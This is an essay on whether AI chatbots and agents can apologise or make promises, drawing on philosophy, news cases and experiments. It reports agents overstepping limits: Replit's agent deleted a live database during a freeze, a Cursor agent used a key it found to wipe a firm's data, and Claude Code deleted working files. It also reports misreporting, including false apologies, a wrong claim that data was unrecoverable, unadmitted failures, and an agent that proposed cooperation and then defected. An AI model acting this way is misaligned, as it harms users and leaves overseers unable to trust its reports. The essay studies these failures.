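One common view is that you can assert something only if you believe it and intend to communicate it. If chatbots have no beliefs or intentions, they can't assert anything, and it would follow that they can't apologise either. Magnus and colleagues are sympathetic to this view, but they know that others dispute it. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, for instance, think that language models probably have something like beliefs. So they give two reasons why apologising would be harder than asserting anyway:

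- An apology is an act. When an umpire calls a player out, the player is out, but a spectator who shouts the same word changes nothing. A chatbot with beliefs might still lack the social standing to make "I apologise" count.
- An apology is in the first person, so the apologiser has to think of the wrong as their own. On their account, chatbots write "I" only because their training text is full of it. If a friend says "I am angry", you don't echo the thought "I am angry", but recognise that your friend is.

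The moral premise is about relationships. Someone who accepts an apology presupposes that the other party is accountable and can credibly commit to doing better. Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots can't make plans, cultivate long relationships or decide to change. Even if a chatbot does better after apologising, its apology didn't express a change of heart. Smith imagines apologising to his dog for neglecting it, and thinks the apology could mean something to him. Magnus and colleagues point out that it doesn't follow that the dog could apologise to Smith.

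They also consider whether users could just pretend that a chatbot is apologising. You can use Orion's belt to find part of the sky without believing in a giant hunter, and you can likewise learn about the world from a chatbot's statements while only pretending that it is telling you things. But pretending that it is sorry teaches you nothing about the world. They allow an exception for a chatbot that apologised more profusely for graver mistakes and refused to apologise for mistakes it hadn't made, because its apologies would carry information.

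Chatbot messages that resemble sincere apologies may therefore mislead people. Designers could respond by having chatbots stop saying "I". Magnus and colleagues don't insist on this, because apologetic wording may make a system easier to use, but they want users to know that they are dealing with a chatbot and who is responsible when it fails.

The point about "I" seems the weakest. Children also learn the word from people who use it to refer to themselves. An agent that reads a log and correctly tells its own commands from the user's has some practical grasp of the difference between itself and the user, whether or not it is self-aware. Some of the moral argument also depends on chatbots forgetting everything between conversations, which a long-running agent with its own records needn't do. The point about standing is stronger, because more ability or memory wouldn't by itself make an agent's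 apology count.

Magnus and colleagues write that they know of no scholar who argues that chatbots can apologise authentically. The more serious disagreement is about how much of an apology's value depends on authenticity.

### Apologies for things that never happened

Chatbots will apologise for things they never did, which supports their case. Besides the giraffe, AI Weirdness got ChatGPT to apologise for advising the writer to trade a cow for three beans, for setting dinosaurs loose in Central Park, and for eating the plums in the icebox. ChatGPT listed the steps it said it was already taking to deal with the dinosaurs, and promised to bring more plums at 9 a.m.

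These examples may be a little unfair, because a person might play along with the joke too. The radish example is more worrying. The writer complained that ChatGPT had told them to plant radishes too late in the season. It had given no such advice, but it apologised, said it had used generic timing better suited to tomatoes or beans, and promised to tailor its advice to radishes in future. The mistake and the explanation are both plausible, and the message does well on the features that depend on wording. But its factual claims are false, there was no earlier reasoning to explain, and the promise won't affect the next conversation.

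So the wording of a chatbot's apology is very poor evidence that it did anything wrong, let alone that it regrets doing so. Researchers could test a system by accusing it of some things it did and others it didn't, and checking whether it apologises only for what it did. ChatGPT fails this test in the radish conversation, but a system that consults accurate records could pass.

InternetUA's *Я щось зламав* (2026), whose title means "I broke something", relays a TechRadar report about an agent that came closer. A developer had told Anthropic's Claude Code to work on copies of some files and leave the originals alone. The copies' test folder contained 614 folders that were pointers to his working files. While clearing up, the agent followed the pointers and deleted about 48,000 working files in less than two minutes. Then it wrote, "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something." The story comes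 from the developer's own post. If it is accurate, that message was more useful to him than the whole apology for the radishes would have been.

### The parts that a system can perform

That message is a reason to treat apology as a set of functions, some of which a system can perform even if it feels nothing. Harland, Dazeley and colleagues describe three in *AI Apology* (2024), a review of research on the subject. An apology can comfort the victim, show that the offender accepts shared standards, and tell the victim what went wrong and what to expect. They argue that to apologise for a failure a user reports, a system has to trace the failure to its own behaviour, explain it and change what it does next. To apologise unprompted, it also has to detect the failure.

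The woman's agent could do much of this. It could check its log and admit that it set the reminder but never sent it. It could correct the error as far as possible by applying for a new permit that morning. If the company had authorised refunds, the agent could give her $60. The agent would lose nothing by the refund, so it wouldn't deter a careless agent the way a costly apology deters cheats in the evolutionary models, but she would have her money back. The agent could also start checking every reminder twice and save that rule for use in its later conversations.

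Comfort is a more difficult case. A kind message can make someone feel better even if nobody is sorry, but it misleads her if it works by making her believe that somebody feels bad.

Accepting responsibility is even harder. Harland and colleagues themselves say that a valid admission of responsibility requires the offender to be accountable as well as to have caused the harm. So dividing an apology into functions doesn't avoid premise (3), that AI systems can't be parties whom others can blame and who can answer. Without a valid admission, the apology is only an accurate report of the error, accompanied by repairs.

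For a missed reminder, that may be all the woman wants, but she would probably want more from her colleague. If he gave her $60 and a better system for reminders, but plainly didn't mind having let her down, she would learn something unpleasant about what he thinks of her. She can't learn that from an agent's lack of remorse, because the agent may not think anything of her at all.

### How a robot's apology can hide people

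A message that satisfies the user might still mislead people about who was at fault. Kureha argues against robot apologies because an apology acknowledges responsibility, which current robots can't have. A robot's apology therefore encourages people to blame the robot and overlook its developers, its operators or their company, who then miss the chance to commit to doing better. Kureha also mentions a worry that if a robot used in the care of sick children injures a child, apologises and promises to improve, the child may trust it although nobody has fixed it. And if robots apologise all the time, human apologies may come to mean less.

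The evidence that apologies shift blame in this way is suggestive. Kureha cites studies in which people hold robots somewhat responsible, though less than they would humans. Kureha also describes an android, Erica, that says "I'm sorry" when it fails to catch what someone said. Its designers intended the apology to make the robot and the user share responsibility for the breakdown, so that the user would keep trying. Their intention doesn't show how many users came to blame Erica instead of its makers.

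Kureha doubts the reply that people treat robots like characters in a story and don't seriously believe the robots are responsible. People tend to resist the idea that robots have feelings, but are more willing to believe that robots have self-control and can tell right from wrong. Someone could therefore be quite sure that Erica feels no regret and still think the mistake was partly its fault.

Kureha still allows for some robot apologies and would decide case by case, looking at how badly the people behind the robot behaved and how strongly users believe that the robot is to blame. If Erica mishears someone, nobody behind the robot has done anything seriously wrong, so an apology from it would misplace little blame. People also apologise for things they aren't responsible for, and others often don't object. Some Japanese businesses even hire out people to apologise on a client's behalf.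 More caution is needed with small children, who may not separate fiction from reality.

The comparison with human habits is less convincing than the point about Erica, since a hired apologiser may also help a client avoid blame. Kureha sees this difficulty and asks whether robotics should copy such habits at all. Kureha objects mainly to a robot apologising *instead of* a person, and sets aside cases in which both apologise.

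In January 2026, after Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced sexualised images of women and children on the platform X, a user asked it for an apology. Grok wrote one, and several news outlets reported that it had apologised, according to Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice*. Freezenet's *Mainstream Media Publishes More Misleading Headlines About AI* shows that Grok also complied when someone requested "a defiant non-apology". A Reuters story carried by WSAU quoted Grok's statement that "we've identified lapses in safeguards", much as it might have quoted a company spokesman. Journalists who contacted xAI received an automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies". Fortune (2026) reported that X's safety account said the platform removes illegal content and suspends accounts, but this describes how X treats offending users and is not an apology for Grok's behaviour.

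The coverage shows reporters using a chatbot's text where they needed an answer from the company. It doesn't prove that readers blamed Grok instead of xAI.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025 the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a platform where people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. He had declared a "code and action freeze", so the agent wasn't supposed to change anything. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

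When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that this was "a catastrophic failure on my part" and that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds". Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* adds that the agent admitted violating explicit instructions and said it had "panicked instead of thinking". When asked to score its own behaviour, it rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100.

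Much of this would meet the criteria on Smith's list. The agent said what it had done, accepted the blame and named the harm. But it also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling the database back, and he then recovered it. So it was wrong about what mattered most to him at that moment. He told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's account instead of relying on it. "Panicked" is also a doubtful explanation. A person might say it, but the word alone is no evidence that anything like panic caused the deletion.

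This was not the agent's first apology. Gizmodo reports that shortly before the deletion, the agent had called itself "lazy and deceptive" and apologised for doing what Lemkin had explicitly told it not to do. At his request, it had also written an apology email, which he said contained lies or half-truths. Anyone who took the first apology as a commitment to follow instructions would have been badly wrong.

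Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". News outlets called his response an apology, although the sentences that Fortune and Tom's Hardware quoted don't include the word "sorry". He said that Replit had started automatically separating development databases from live ones, would improve its rollback system, and was building a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking their code. NDTV reports that he also offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. Lemkin replied, "Mega improvements - love it!"

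The company did far more than the agent to put things right, even though its apology was far less effusive. If the separation works, it will protect the next customer's live data whether or not the next agent is contrite. An agent couldn't redesign Replit, though it could pass on Lemkin's complaint and follow its instructions better.

It is less clear how to divide the blame. The Stack notes that Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events, and that the agent ran on models made by Anthropic. But Masad said the deletion should never be possible and changed the platform to prevent it. Although he didn't use the word "sorry", that comes close to admitting that Replit should have built the platform differently.

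### When a company can apologise for its system

After users provoked its chatbot Tay into spreading hate speech, Microsoft apologised and admitted that it hadn't tested Tay well enough against that kind of abuse. Kureha thinks the company was the right one to apologise. Microsoft could apologise for its own negligence, so it didn't have to apologise on Tay's behalf, as a parent might for a toddler.

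As a general rule, a company seems to have the standing to apologise for its system's mistake if something it did or neglected to do contributed to the mistake, such as testing the system poorly or giving it too much access. The company doesn't need to have foreseen the exact failure. If a customer deliberately turned off a safeguard after a clear warning, the company may owe them only an explanation and perhaps some sympathy.

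Several companies are often involved. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* describes how, in April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to send a deletion command to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation. When Crane asked the agent what had happened, it wrote that it had guessed and had violated every principle it had been given.

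In that confession, the agent takes all the blame, but by Crane's account the fault was much more widespread. Cursor and Anthropic might have to answer for an agent that guessed, Railway for the missing confirmation, and PocketOS for leaving a powerful key where the agent could find it. PocketOS might owe its customers an apology for their lost reservations, even if it was also a victim. Railway said it had restored the data, which was a useful part of the remedy whoever was most at fault.

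An agent is rarely in a position to divide up the blame, so its message should stick to what it can check: what it did, what the damage is, whether anyone can undo it, and whom to contact. The Tom's Hardware article *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that an agent deleted a law professor's lecture notes in November 2026 and blamed "my own carelessness". Telling him that Dropbox still had copies of the files would have been more helpful than self-criticism.

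The woman's agent might write: "Your reminder for Thursday at nine didn't go out. My log shows that I set it, but the scheduler never ran it. You can claim the $60 from the company here." Adding "sorry" probably does little harm, as long as the message makes clear who is responsible. The company should then apologise in its own name, pay the fine and say what it has changed. If it sends the same paragraph to everyone who misses a reminder and never repairs the scheduler, its apology will be as rote as the bank's recording.

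## How far an AI apology should change trust

The woman will have to decide before her next deadline whether to leave it to the agent again or also set an alarm herself, whoever apologises to her. An apology can help her decide only if she learns something from it about how likely the agent is to fail.

### Trust and reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier pointed out that people can rely on someone without trusting them. Immanuel Kant took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had overslept one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them, because he had never agreed to keep time for them. But someone you trust can betray you. Richard Holton explains the difference with Strawson's participant attitude. On Holton's account, you trust someone if you rely on them and are ready to feel betrayed if they let you down.

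The woman trusts her colleague in this sense. She may feel betrayed by her agent too, but if agents can't yet answer for what they do, reliance is the more fitting attitude. She relies on the agent when she acts on the expectation that it will perform, without thinking it owes her anything. She can still trust or distrust the company that runs it.

Holton imagines a shopkeeper who learns that a new employee has a conviction for petty theft. The shopkeeper can decide to trust him with the till without first being convinced that he is honest. Similarly, the woman might give her colleague another chance because he is plainly sorry, even if she suspects that he will forget again. He would notice the gesture and might try harder because of it. She has little reason to expect the agent to respond this way, so her trust in it can depend mostly on how reliable it is.

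### When to stop checking

Trust calibration means matching how much you rely on a system to how reliable it is for the task. In many everyday cases, a simple rule is to use the system's work unchecked only if the chance of an error, multiplied by the loss it would cause, is less than the effort of checking.

Suppose a missed reminder costs the woman $100, counting the fine and an afternoon of phone calls, and setting a backup alarm takes $3 worth of her time. If the agent's reliability is *r*, she loses an average of (1 − *r*) × $100 by not setting the alarm, so the alarm is worth setting if *r* is below 97%. If the agent is 95% reliable, she should set it, because skipping it would cost her $5 on average. If the agent is 99% reliable, skipping it would cost her $1 on average, which is less than the $3 she would spend setting it.

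The threshold varies a lot between tasks, so she can't choose one level of reliance on the agent for all of them. If forgetting to water a plant would cost her only $5, a $3 check isn't worth it unless the agent fails more than 60% of the time. If a mistake about her medicine could do $30,000 of harm, the same check is worth it unless the agent is more than 99.99% reliable.

An apology should change her decision only if a reliable agent would be more likely to send it than an unreliable one. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody has fixed the fault. The agent is 99% reliable if the fault has been fixed and 90% reliable if it hasn't. Its expected reliability is therefore 94.5%, so she should set the alarm. If the agent would apologise in the same words whether or not the fault has been fixed, the apology doesn't change that estimate, and she should still set the alarm.

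Now suppose that the message reports a repair, and that agents send it in 80% of cases where somebody has fixed the fault and 8% of cases where nobody has. If the fault is as likely to have been fixed as not, ten out of eleven of these messages will come from repaired agents. Her estimate of the agent's reliability should rise to about 98%, and she can stop setting the alarm. With the same starting odds, a repaired agent must be more than three and a half times as likely as an unrepaired one to send a message for that message to raise her estimate above 97%.

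An apology can also give the woman reason to trust the agent less. If she hadn't noticed the missed reminder, she would learn that the agent is less reliable than she thought. But she should want such messages, because the failures that hurt her most are the ones she doesn't hear about in time. If an agent works 96% of the time and never reports a failure, it fails silently 4% of the time, so she needs the alarm. If another agent works 95% of the time but reports four out of five failures early enough for her to act, it fails silently only 1% of the time, so she can do without the alarm as long as acting on the reports takes little effort.

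### What four models did after apologising

Researchers can measure whether an AI system's apologies predict what it does next. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8, Mistral Large 3 and GPT-5.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma between August and October 2026, with each model playing against a copy of itself.

The researchers gave the agents a made-up result for a first round they hadn't played, for instance that one agent had defected and got no penalty points while the other had cooperated and got 10. Each agent then decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words if it did, and picked a reason from a list. After seeing each other's messages, both chose whether to cooperate in the next round, which was the last.

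The study contains 8,640 records of such pairs. In 7,680 of them, the agents also learned what had happened one round earlier and who had apologised for it. In 480 others, an agent that apologised could take over some of its partner's penalty points as compensation. The table covers the other 8,160 records, in which apologising added no penalty points.

| Model and situation | Cooperated next, if it had apologised | Cooperated next, if it had not |
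|---|---|---|
| Claude, after it alone defected | 73% | 41% |
| Claude, after both defected | 79% | 51% |
| Claude, after only its partner defected | 48% | 68% |
| Mistral, after both defected | 49% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5, after it alone defected | 96% | Almost always apologised |
| GPT-5.5, after both defected | 100% | Almost always apologised |
| Gemini, after it alone defected | 99% | Almost always apologised |
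| Gemini, after both defected | 99% | Almost always apologised |

When Claude had defected, its apology was a good sign, but not necessarily a reason for anyone to decide differently. If these rates carried over to a task where failure costs $100, a user who can check for $3 should do so even if Claude apologises. The apology would change that decision only if checking cost between $27 and $59.

An apology from Mistral after both agents had defected was a reason for its partner to expect less cooperation, because Mistral cooperated almost every time it didn't apologise.

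GPT-5.5 apologised almost every time it had defected, so its apology couldn't help its partner predict whether it would then cooperate. The partner had excellent grounds for expecting cooperation, but these came from GPT-5.5's general behaviour. GPT-5.5 and Gemini rarely apologised when they had cooperated, so an apology from either was a sign that it had defected. The partner in this game already knew that, but such an apology could be useful to someone who hadn't noticed an error. Mistral's would be less useful because, when it had no information about earlier rounds, it apologised every time exactly one agent had defected, whichever agent that was.

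These results are associations. The agents chose whether to apologise, and something else, such as the history between them, may have influenced both the apology and the next move. After defecting alone, Claude apologised in about 70% of cases if both agents had apologised in the round before, but in 23% if only Claude had. A friendly history might make Claude more likely both to apologise and to cooperate.

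Someone who only wants to predict Claude's next move can use the association between its apologies and later cooperation without knowing what explains it, as long as the association holds in their situation. A developer who wants Claude to cooperate more needs to know the explanation, because training Claude to apologise after every defection might not change how often it cooperates. In that case, its apologies would become as uninformative as GPT-5.5's.

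The reasons agents give for apologising don't reliably show whether they will cooperate. After defecting against a partner that cooperated, both Claude and Mistral sometimes said they were apologising to repair trust. When agents with one round of history gave this reason, both players cooperated in the next round in about 74% of Claude's cases and 23% of Mistral's. In one exchange, a Claude agent apologised, proposed that both choose the cooperative option, and then defected while its partner cooperated.

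Compensation wasn't a dependable sign either. The researchers ran 30 trials per model in which the agent had defected alone and could offer compensation:

- GPT-5.5 paid in 29 trials, and both agents cooperated next in all 29.
- Gemini paid in only eight trials, and both agents cooperated in all eight. In the other 22, the apologising agent still cooperated every time, but its partner defected in 18.
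- Claude paid in 14 trials, and both agents cooperated in three of them. They did so in nine of the 16 trials in which Claude apologised without paying.
- Mistral paid every time. It then cooperated in 18 trials, but its partner did so in only one.

In the evolutionary models, costly apologies worked because they left the offender worse off. Here the agents gave up points that had no effect on what happened to them later, so this isn't a strong test of the theory. It does show that people can't interpret a payment from an AI agent the way they might interpret one from a person who needed the money.

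An agent in this game can cooperate whenever it chooses to, but the woman's agent may have failed because a scheduler broke. In that case, even a perfectly reliable sign of willingness would give her no evidence about whether Thursday's reminder will arrive.

### What people like, and what brings them back

Most people who receive an apology from a chatbot have no such figures, so they have to judge by the message. The preregistered study *Who's Sorry Now* had 162 participants read conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake with a fictional user called Alice. The chatbot suggested nursing or teaching to her because she was a woman, cited an article that didn't exist, or got the time of a reservation wrong. Participants then chose one apology from each pair they were shown. The rote apology was just "I'm sorry", the empathic one described the harm, and the explanatory one gave a cause.

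Participants liked explanatory apologies best overall and rote ones least. When the error was a gender stereotype, though, they preferred empathetic apologies, partly because blaming the training data sounded like an excuse. They had no clear preference when the chatbot had invented a source. When participants explained why they chose a rote apology, 61% of the explanations praised it for being short and direct.

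The study measured which apologies people preferred, not how much they would rely on the chatbot afterwards. Every conversation ended with the chatbot correcting its mistake and Alice thanking it, whichever apology the participant chose. Participants also couldn't check the explanations, so "I didn't account for the time zone difference" would have been just as appealing if it had been false.

Some participants rejected an explanatory apology because the explanation made the chatbot less credible. Lowering credibility can be a merit of such an apology. After inventing an article, the chatbot explained that it generates answers from patterns in its training data without checking them. Anyone who believed that should have become more careful about its next citation.

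An apology can also make a system seem better than it is. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, a small study with 37 participants, people thought AI agents that accepted blame and apologised sincerely were more intelligent than agents that blamed others. Accepting blame is poor evidence of intelligence. *Who's Sorry Now* describes a finding by Kim and Song that human-like agents restored trust better by blaming themselves, while machine-like agents did better by blaming something external. A designer who cared only about restoring trust would therefore choose the explanation to suit the agent's appearance, whatever had gone wrong.

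Konopka and Wiesche (2025), in *Can “AI” Repair Trust?*, compared apologies with more technical ways of regaining users' trust. In their experiment, 357 people used a customer service chatbot in a simulated online shop, and it either misunderstood them or failed to understand them at all. People trusted the chatbot more afterwards if it apologised, explained what had led to its answer or offered alternatives to choose from than if it did nothing. Asking users questions about the error didn't help.

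Their later experiment, with 261 participants, also looked at what people did. TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair* reports that human-like responses (apologies and questions) restored reported trust about as well as technical explanations, but significantly more people kept using the system after technical explanations. Researchers who ask people only how much they trust a system could miss this difference.

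However, people may regain trust in an agent, or keep using it, without their trust matching its reliability. Suppose the woman's agent is still only 90% reliable, and a well-written message persuades her to stop setting her $3 alarm. She will then lose an average of $10 per reminder, so the message makes her $7 worse off each time. If the agent is now 99% reliable and she keeps setting the alarm, she wastes an average of $2 each time, and the same message would help her. An experiment that counts only how many people come back would count both outcomes as successes.

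The same caution applies to measuring how much people rely on a system's advice. Ufeoshi and colleagues mention that Turel and Cui's *Apologizing artificial intelligence* (2026) examined the effects of AI and human apologies on reliance. To study whether that reliance is calibrated, researchers could secretly improve half of the systems after the error and leave the rest unchanged. A good apology would lead people to rely on the improved systems again and stay wary of the others.

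### Apologising when nothing is wrong

ChatGPT apologised for radish advice it had never given. Other chatbot apologies are vague enough to fit any occasion. Magnus and colleagues quote one that begins "I apologize if my previous response was unclear or did not meet your expectations."

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) measured how models respond when a user disagrees with them. About a third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 58.7% of those still maintained the original claim, compared with 68.1% of replies without one. So a model that apologised was only slightly more likely to have changed its position. Models apologised in 22.5% of replies to mild challenges and 42.4% of replies to strong ones. The woman could therefore get more apologies from her agent by complaining more forcefully, without learning any more about what went wrong.

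A model that sticks to its claim may be right. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) tested how often four small open models give up correct answers. It gave them multiple-choice questions and responded to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", a challenge that contained no information about the question. One model, OLMo-2 7B, opened 80% of its replies to the challenge with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize", but gave up only about 20% of its correct answers.

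The challenge wasn't always harmful. When another model, Qwen3-4B, had room for a full reply, it abandoned 13.6% of its correct answers but corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones. When it had to answer in at most 96 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), it corrected only 12.3%. Lee gives a rule for when such a challenge helps. If *a* is the share of answers that were right to begin with, *k* the share of right answers the model abandons and *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects, accuracy changes by

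(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

With full replies, Qwen3-4B started with 66% of its answers right. Asking "Are you sure?" corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers, which added about 14.7 percentage points to its accuracy (0.34 × 43.2), but made 13.6% of its right answers wrong, which subtracted about 9 points (0.66 × 13.6). At the same rates, the question would have lowered the model's accuracy if it had started above about 76%. The question is therefore worse for a system that is usually right, because more of its answers can change from right to wrong.

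*Not One Belief* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. Challenges without reasons led the model to abandon correct answers, but neither challenging it nor asking again corrected wrong ones. The kind of question may explain the difference. A model can work through a multiple-choice question again, but a short factual question may give it nothing to work through.

Simply making a model more stubborn isn't a good solution. Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity so that it never gave up a correct answer when it had to answer without reasoning first. But the rate at which it corrected wrong answers also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%.

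### Keeping quiet when something is wrong

Other failures go in the opposite direction. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that models can retract their own incorrect answers but seldom do. It also found, by examining and altering the models' internal states, that retraction depends on something like belief, so a model doesn't retract a wrong answer that it internally treats as correct. A retraction can therefore be more informative than an apology, but the absence of one is little reassurance, because the model may be confidently wrong.

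Training can also make admissions unreliable. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) mostly studies small models on an arithmetic puzzle, in which a model has to combine four numbers to reach a target and a computer can check the result exactly. The researchers took a model that already tended to report its failures and trained it with rewards for solving puzzles, but none for admitting that it had failed.

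Across 20 repeats of this training, the models had fairly similar success rates on puzzles, between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Tiny differences in how the computer rounded numbers could change this share. With everything else in the training set-up held fixed, it ranged from 19% to 85%. A model that didn't admit a failure either ended without mentioning it or presented the wrong answer as correct.

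This matters for anyone who relies on an agent to report its own mistakes. A developer could retrain the agent and see no drop in task performance, even though users had lost the warnings that made it safe to leave unchecked. In the earlier example, an agent that worked 95% of the time and reported four out of five failures didn't need a backup alarm. If it reported only one in five, it would fail silently 4% of the time instead of 1%, and would need the alarm.

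The researchers also found ways to make behaviour more consistent. When no rule governed the phrase "Thanks for the question", whether models included it varied enormously between training runs. When the researchers trained models to say it after one marker and omit it after another, all 20 followed the rule halfway through training, and 19 still did at the end. This suggests that developers should train models explicitly on when to report a failure. Admissions also became more consistent when the researchers discouraged models from drifting away from their original behaviour on failed attempts, though this made the smallest models somewhat worse at solving puzzles.

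These were mostly small models solving puzzles, but leading developers' models also sometimes fail to admit problems. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its new models failed to mention obstacles more often in two of its tests. If a reminder agent with this fault lost access to the woman's calendar, it might do what it could without it and tell her that everything was ready. So developers should measure how often each new version of an agent admits its failures, and tell users if the rate has fallen.

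### What the message should contain

A useful apology gives the user what she needs to decide what to check. This suggests five things to include:

- What went wrong. The cause should come from a log or a test, and the agent should say so if it doesn't know. An invented cause may lead the woman to check the wrong things.
- How far the error reaches. If the scheduler lost one reminder, it may have lost others, and she still has time to save those. A chatbot that has invented one citation should say which of its other citations nobody has checked.
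- What has changed. The message should name a change that somebody has made and describe how they tested it. "I'll be more careful" isn't enough, because an agent can write that without changing anything.
- What has not changed. If the same failure could happen again, she needs to know when to keep her alarm.
- Who will put it right. The agent may be able to send a new reminder, but it can't redesign the scheduler. The message should say who can, which also reduces the risk, raised by Kureha, that people will blame the machine and overlook whoever is responsible for it.

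A test needs enough trials to be worth reporting. An agent that is only 97% reliable will usually pass a single trial, so one success is very weak evidence of a repair. The same agent would get through 100 reminders in a row only about 5% of the time, so a run of 100 successes is fairly good evidence that an agent has passed the woman's threshold, provided that the test reminders resemble hers.

A message along these lines can still be short:

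> Your parking permit reminder didn't go out on Thursday. The log shows that the scheduler lost every reminder set on Monday afternoon, including yours for the dentist on the 14th, which I have set again. Engineers repaired the scheduler on Friday, and the next 400 reminders all went out. I still can't warn you if one is going to fail, so I suggest keeping a backup for anything expensive. The billing team will refund your $60 by Tuesday.

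If this is true, the woman can stop setting alarms for $100 deadlines. An agent that failed even 1% of the time would have less than a 2% chance of getting through 400 reminders without a failure. For a deadline that could cost her $3,000, a $3 alarm is still worth setting unless the agent is more than 99.9% reliable, which 400 successes aren't enough to show.

Companies may be reluctant to tell customers what is still broken, because doing so could drive some of them away. But a customer who hears only about the repair may stop checking too soon, and the next failure will then do her more harm. The message should not say "It won't happen again", because even 400 successful reminders can't show that.

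## Promises made by AI agents

"It won't happen again" is worded as a promise, as was the message that caused the trouble, "I will remind you". An AI agent can produce such words without giving anything up. Their value to the woman depends on what kind of statement they make and who is answerable for it.

### Four things "I'll remind you" can mean

The words might be a prediction. If the reminder then doesn't arrive, the prediction was wrong, but nobody has broken a commitment. They might instead state an intention, as when the woman's colleague says he is going to try the new café on Thursday. He can change his mind, although he has misled her if he never meant to go. If he promises her a reminder, she can demand it, and he has to ask her to release him if he would rather not give it. A joint commitment binds both sides, for instance if the two of them agree to renew their permits together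 at lunchtime.

A quick way to tell these apart is to ask who can call the thing off. Nobody can call off a prediction. A speaker can drop an intention alone, but only the person who received a promise can release the speaker from it, and ending a joint commitment takes both parties. (Gilbert counts promises as joint commitments too, because on her account two people together endorse a plan for one of them to act.)

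The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes several explanations of why promises bind people, two of which are especially useful here. T. M. Scanlon argues, roughly, that if you deliberately lead someone to expect you to do something, knowing that she wants this assurance, you must do it unless she releases you. David Owens thinks that people often want authority over what others do, and that a promise gives them some.

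Scanlon's explanation requires knowledge and intentions that an AI agent may not have, but a company could have them. It might release an assistant that writes "I'll remind you", knowing that customers want to rely on those words, and advertise it on that basis. The authority Owens describes would be useful to the woman in an office where several people give the same agent instructions, if a promise to her stopped the others from cancelling her reminder. It seems to add nothing when only she instructs the agent, because she can already tell it what to do.

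### Who owes her the reminder?

If a neighbour promises to mow your lawn, he owes the mowing to you, not to the rest of the street. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr (2025) argues that because promises are owed to particular people, chatbots raise a special problem of responsibility gaps. A responsibility gap is a harm that it seems someone should answer for, although no one fittingly can. A chatbot makes a promise only if someone in particular owes the user what was promised. But the chatbot seems incapable of owing anything, and Löhr thinks that often nobody else owes it either.

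Other philosophers say that a chatbot speaks as a proxy for the people behind it, who are responsible for what it says. One of them, Philip Nickel, calls it "absurd" to hold a computer system accountable for a promise. Löhr accepts the proxy view for purchases. If you order chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and socks arrive, Amazon owes you the apology. But suppose a future Alexa, which learns from its owner, agrees to turn the oven on at six, and the owner comes home to cold food. The manual warned that it would make mistakes while it learned, and Amazon's technicians find nothing wrong. Nobody at Amazon could have predicted or controlled the failure, so Löhr thinks it makes no sense to resent anyone there for it. We then have to say either that chatbots don't really speak or that some of them can be responsible in a broader sense. Löhr prefers the second option.

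Löhr is right that a promise needs someone in particular who owes it. It is less clear that a lack of control frees the company from responsibility. An insurer can't predict or prevent a fire in your house, but it has to pay for one because it promised to. People can commit to outcomes they don't control, so a company could commit to honoring whatever its assistant promises, within limits it sets.

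The warning in the manual is a better reason to excuse Amazon, but accepting it would make promises too easy to escape. The argument is that if customers know the assistant often fails, perhaps "I'll turn the oven on" is only a prediction, so nobody has an obligation to turn the oven on and there is no gap. But Scanlon considers a friend who has broken so many promises that nobody expects him to keep the next one, and the friend still seems bound by it. A company is rather like that friend if its assistant says "I'll do it" forty times a week while the company tells customers in the manual not to believe it. The company should either honor those words or have the assistant use different ones.

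This leaves a smaller gap than Löhr's. Even if Amazon pays for a takeaway, nobody may have personally let the owner down, as a flatmate who forgot the oven would have. Most people could probably accept that in the case of an oven.

### Robots that people feel committed to

Researchers were asking similar questions about robots before chatbots became common. *(How) Can robots make commitments?* (2014) discusses designing robots that make commitments and are motivated to honour them. *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction* (Michael and Salice, 2016) considers the objection that robots can't commit, because keeping a commitment means resisting tempting alternatives and a robot will always choose whatever its programming ranks highest.

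They set this objection aside and aim for something easier, a *sense* of commitment. On their account, a person senses that someone is committed to her to the extent that she expects them to do their part because her goal depends on it. This sense can arise without an agreement. If two factory workers have smoked together every afternoon for years and one doesn't turn up, both will probably feel that she owes an explanation. A man who picks up a ball while tidying may feel obliged to play fetch because his dog now expects it.

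A person can feel this sense of commitment towards a robot without believing that the robot can really commit itself. Michael and Salice hoped that patients would take their pills more regularly if they had told a robot nurse they would, and that rescue workers would be more willing to rely on robots. In *Joint commitments and group identification in human-robot interaction*, Salice and Michael (2017) asked what it would take for people to identify with a group that includes a robot. In *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction*, Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues (2019) compared two philosophical approaches to commitment as guides for robots that perform joint tasks with people. In *Feeling committed to a robot*, Powell and Michael (2019) suggested that people who feel committed to a robot may be more patient when it works badly and stay alert when it works so well that the task gets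 boring.

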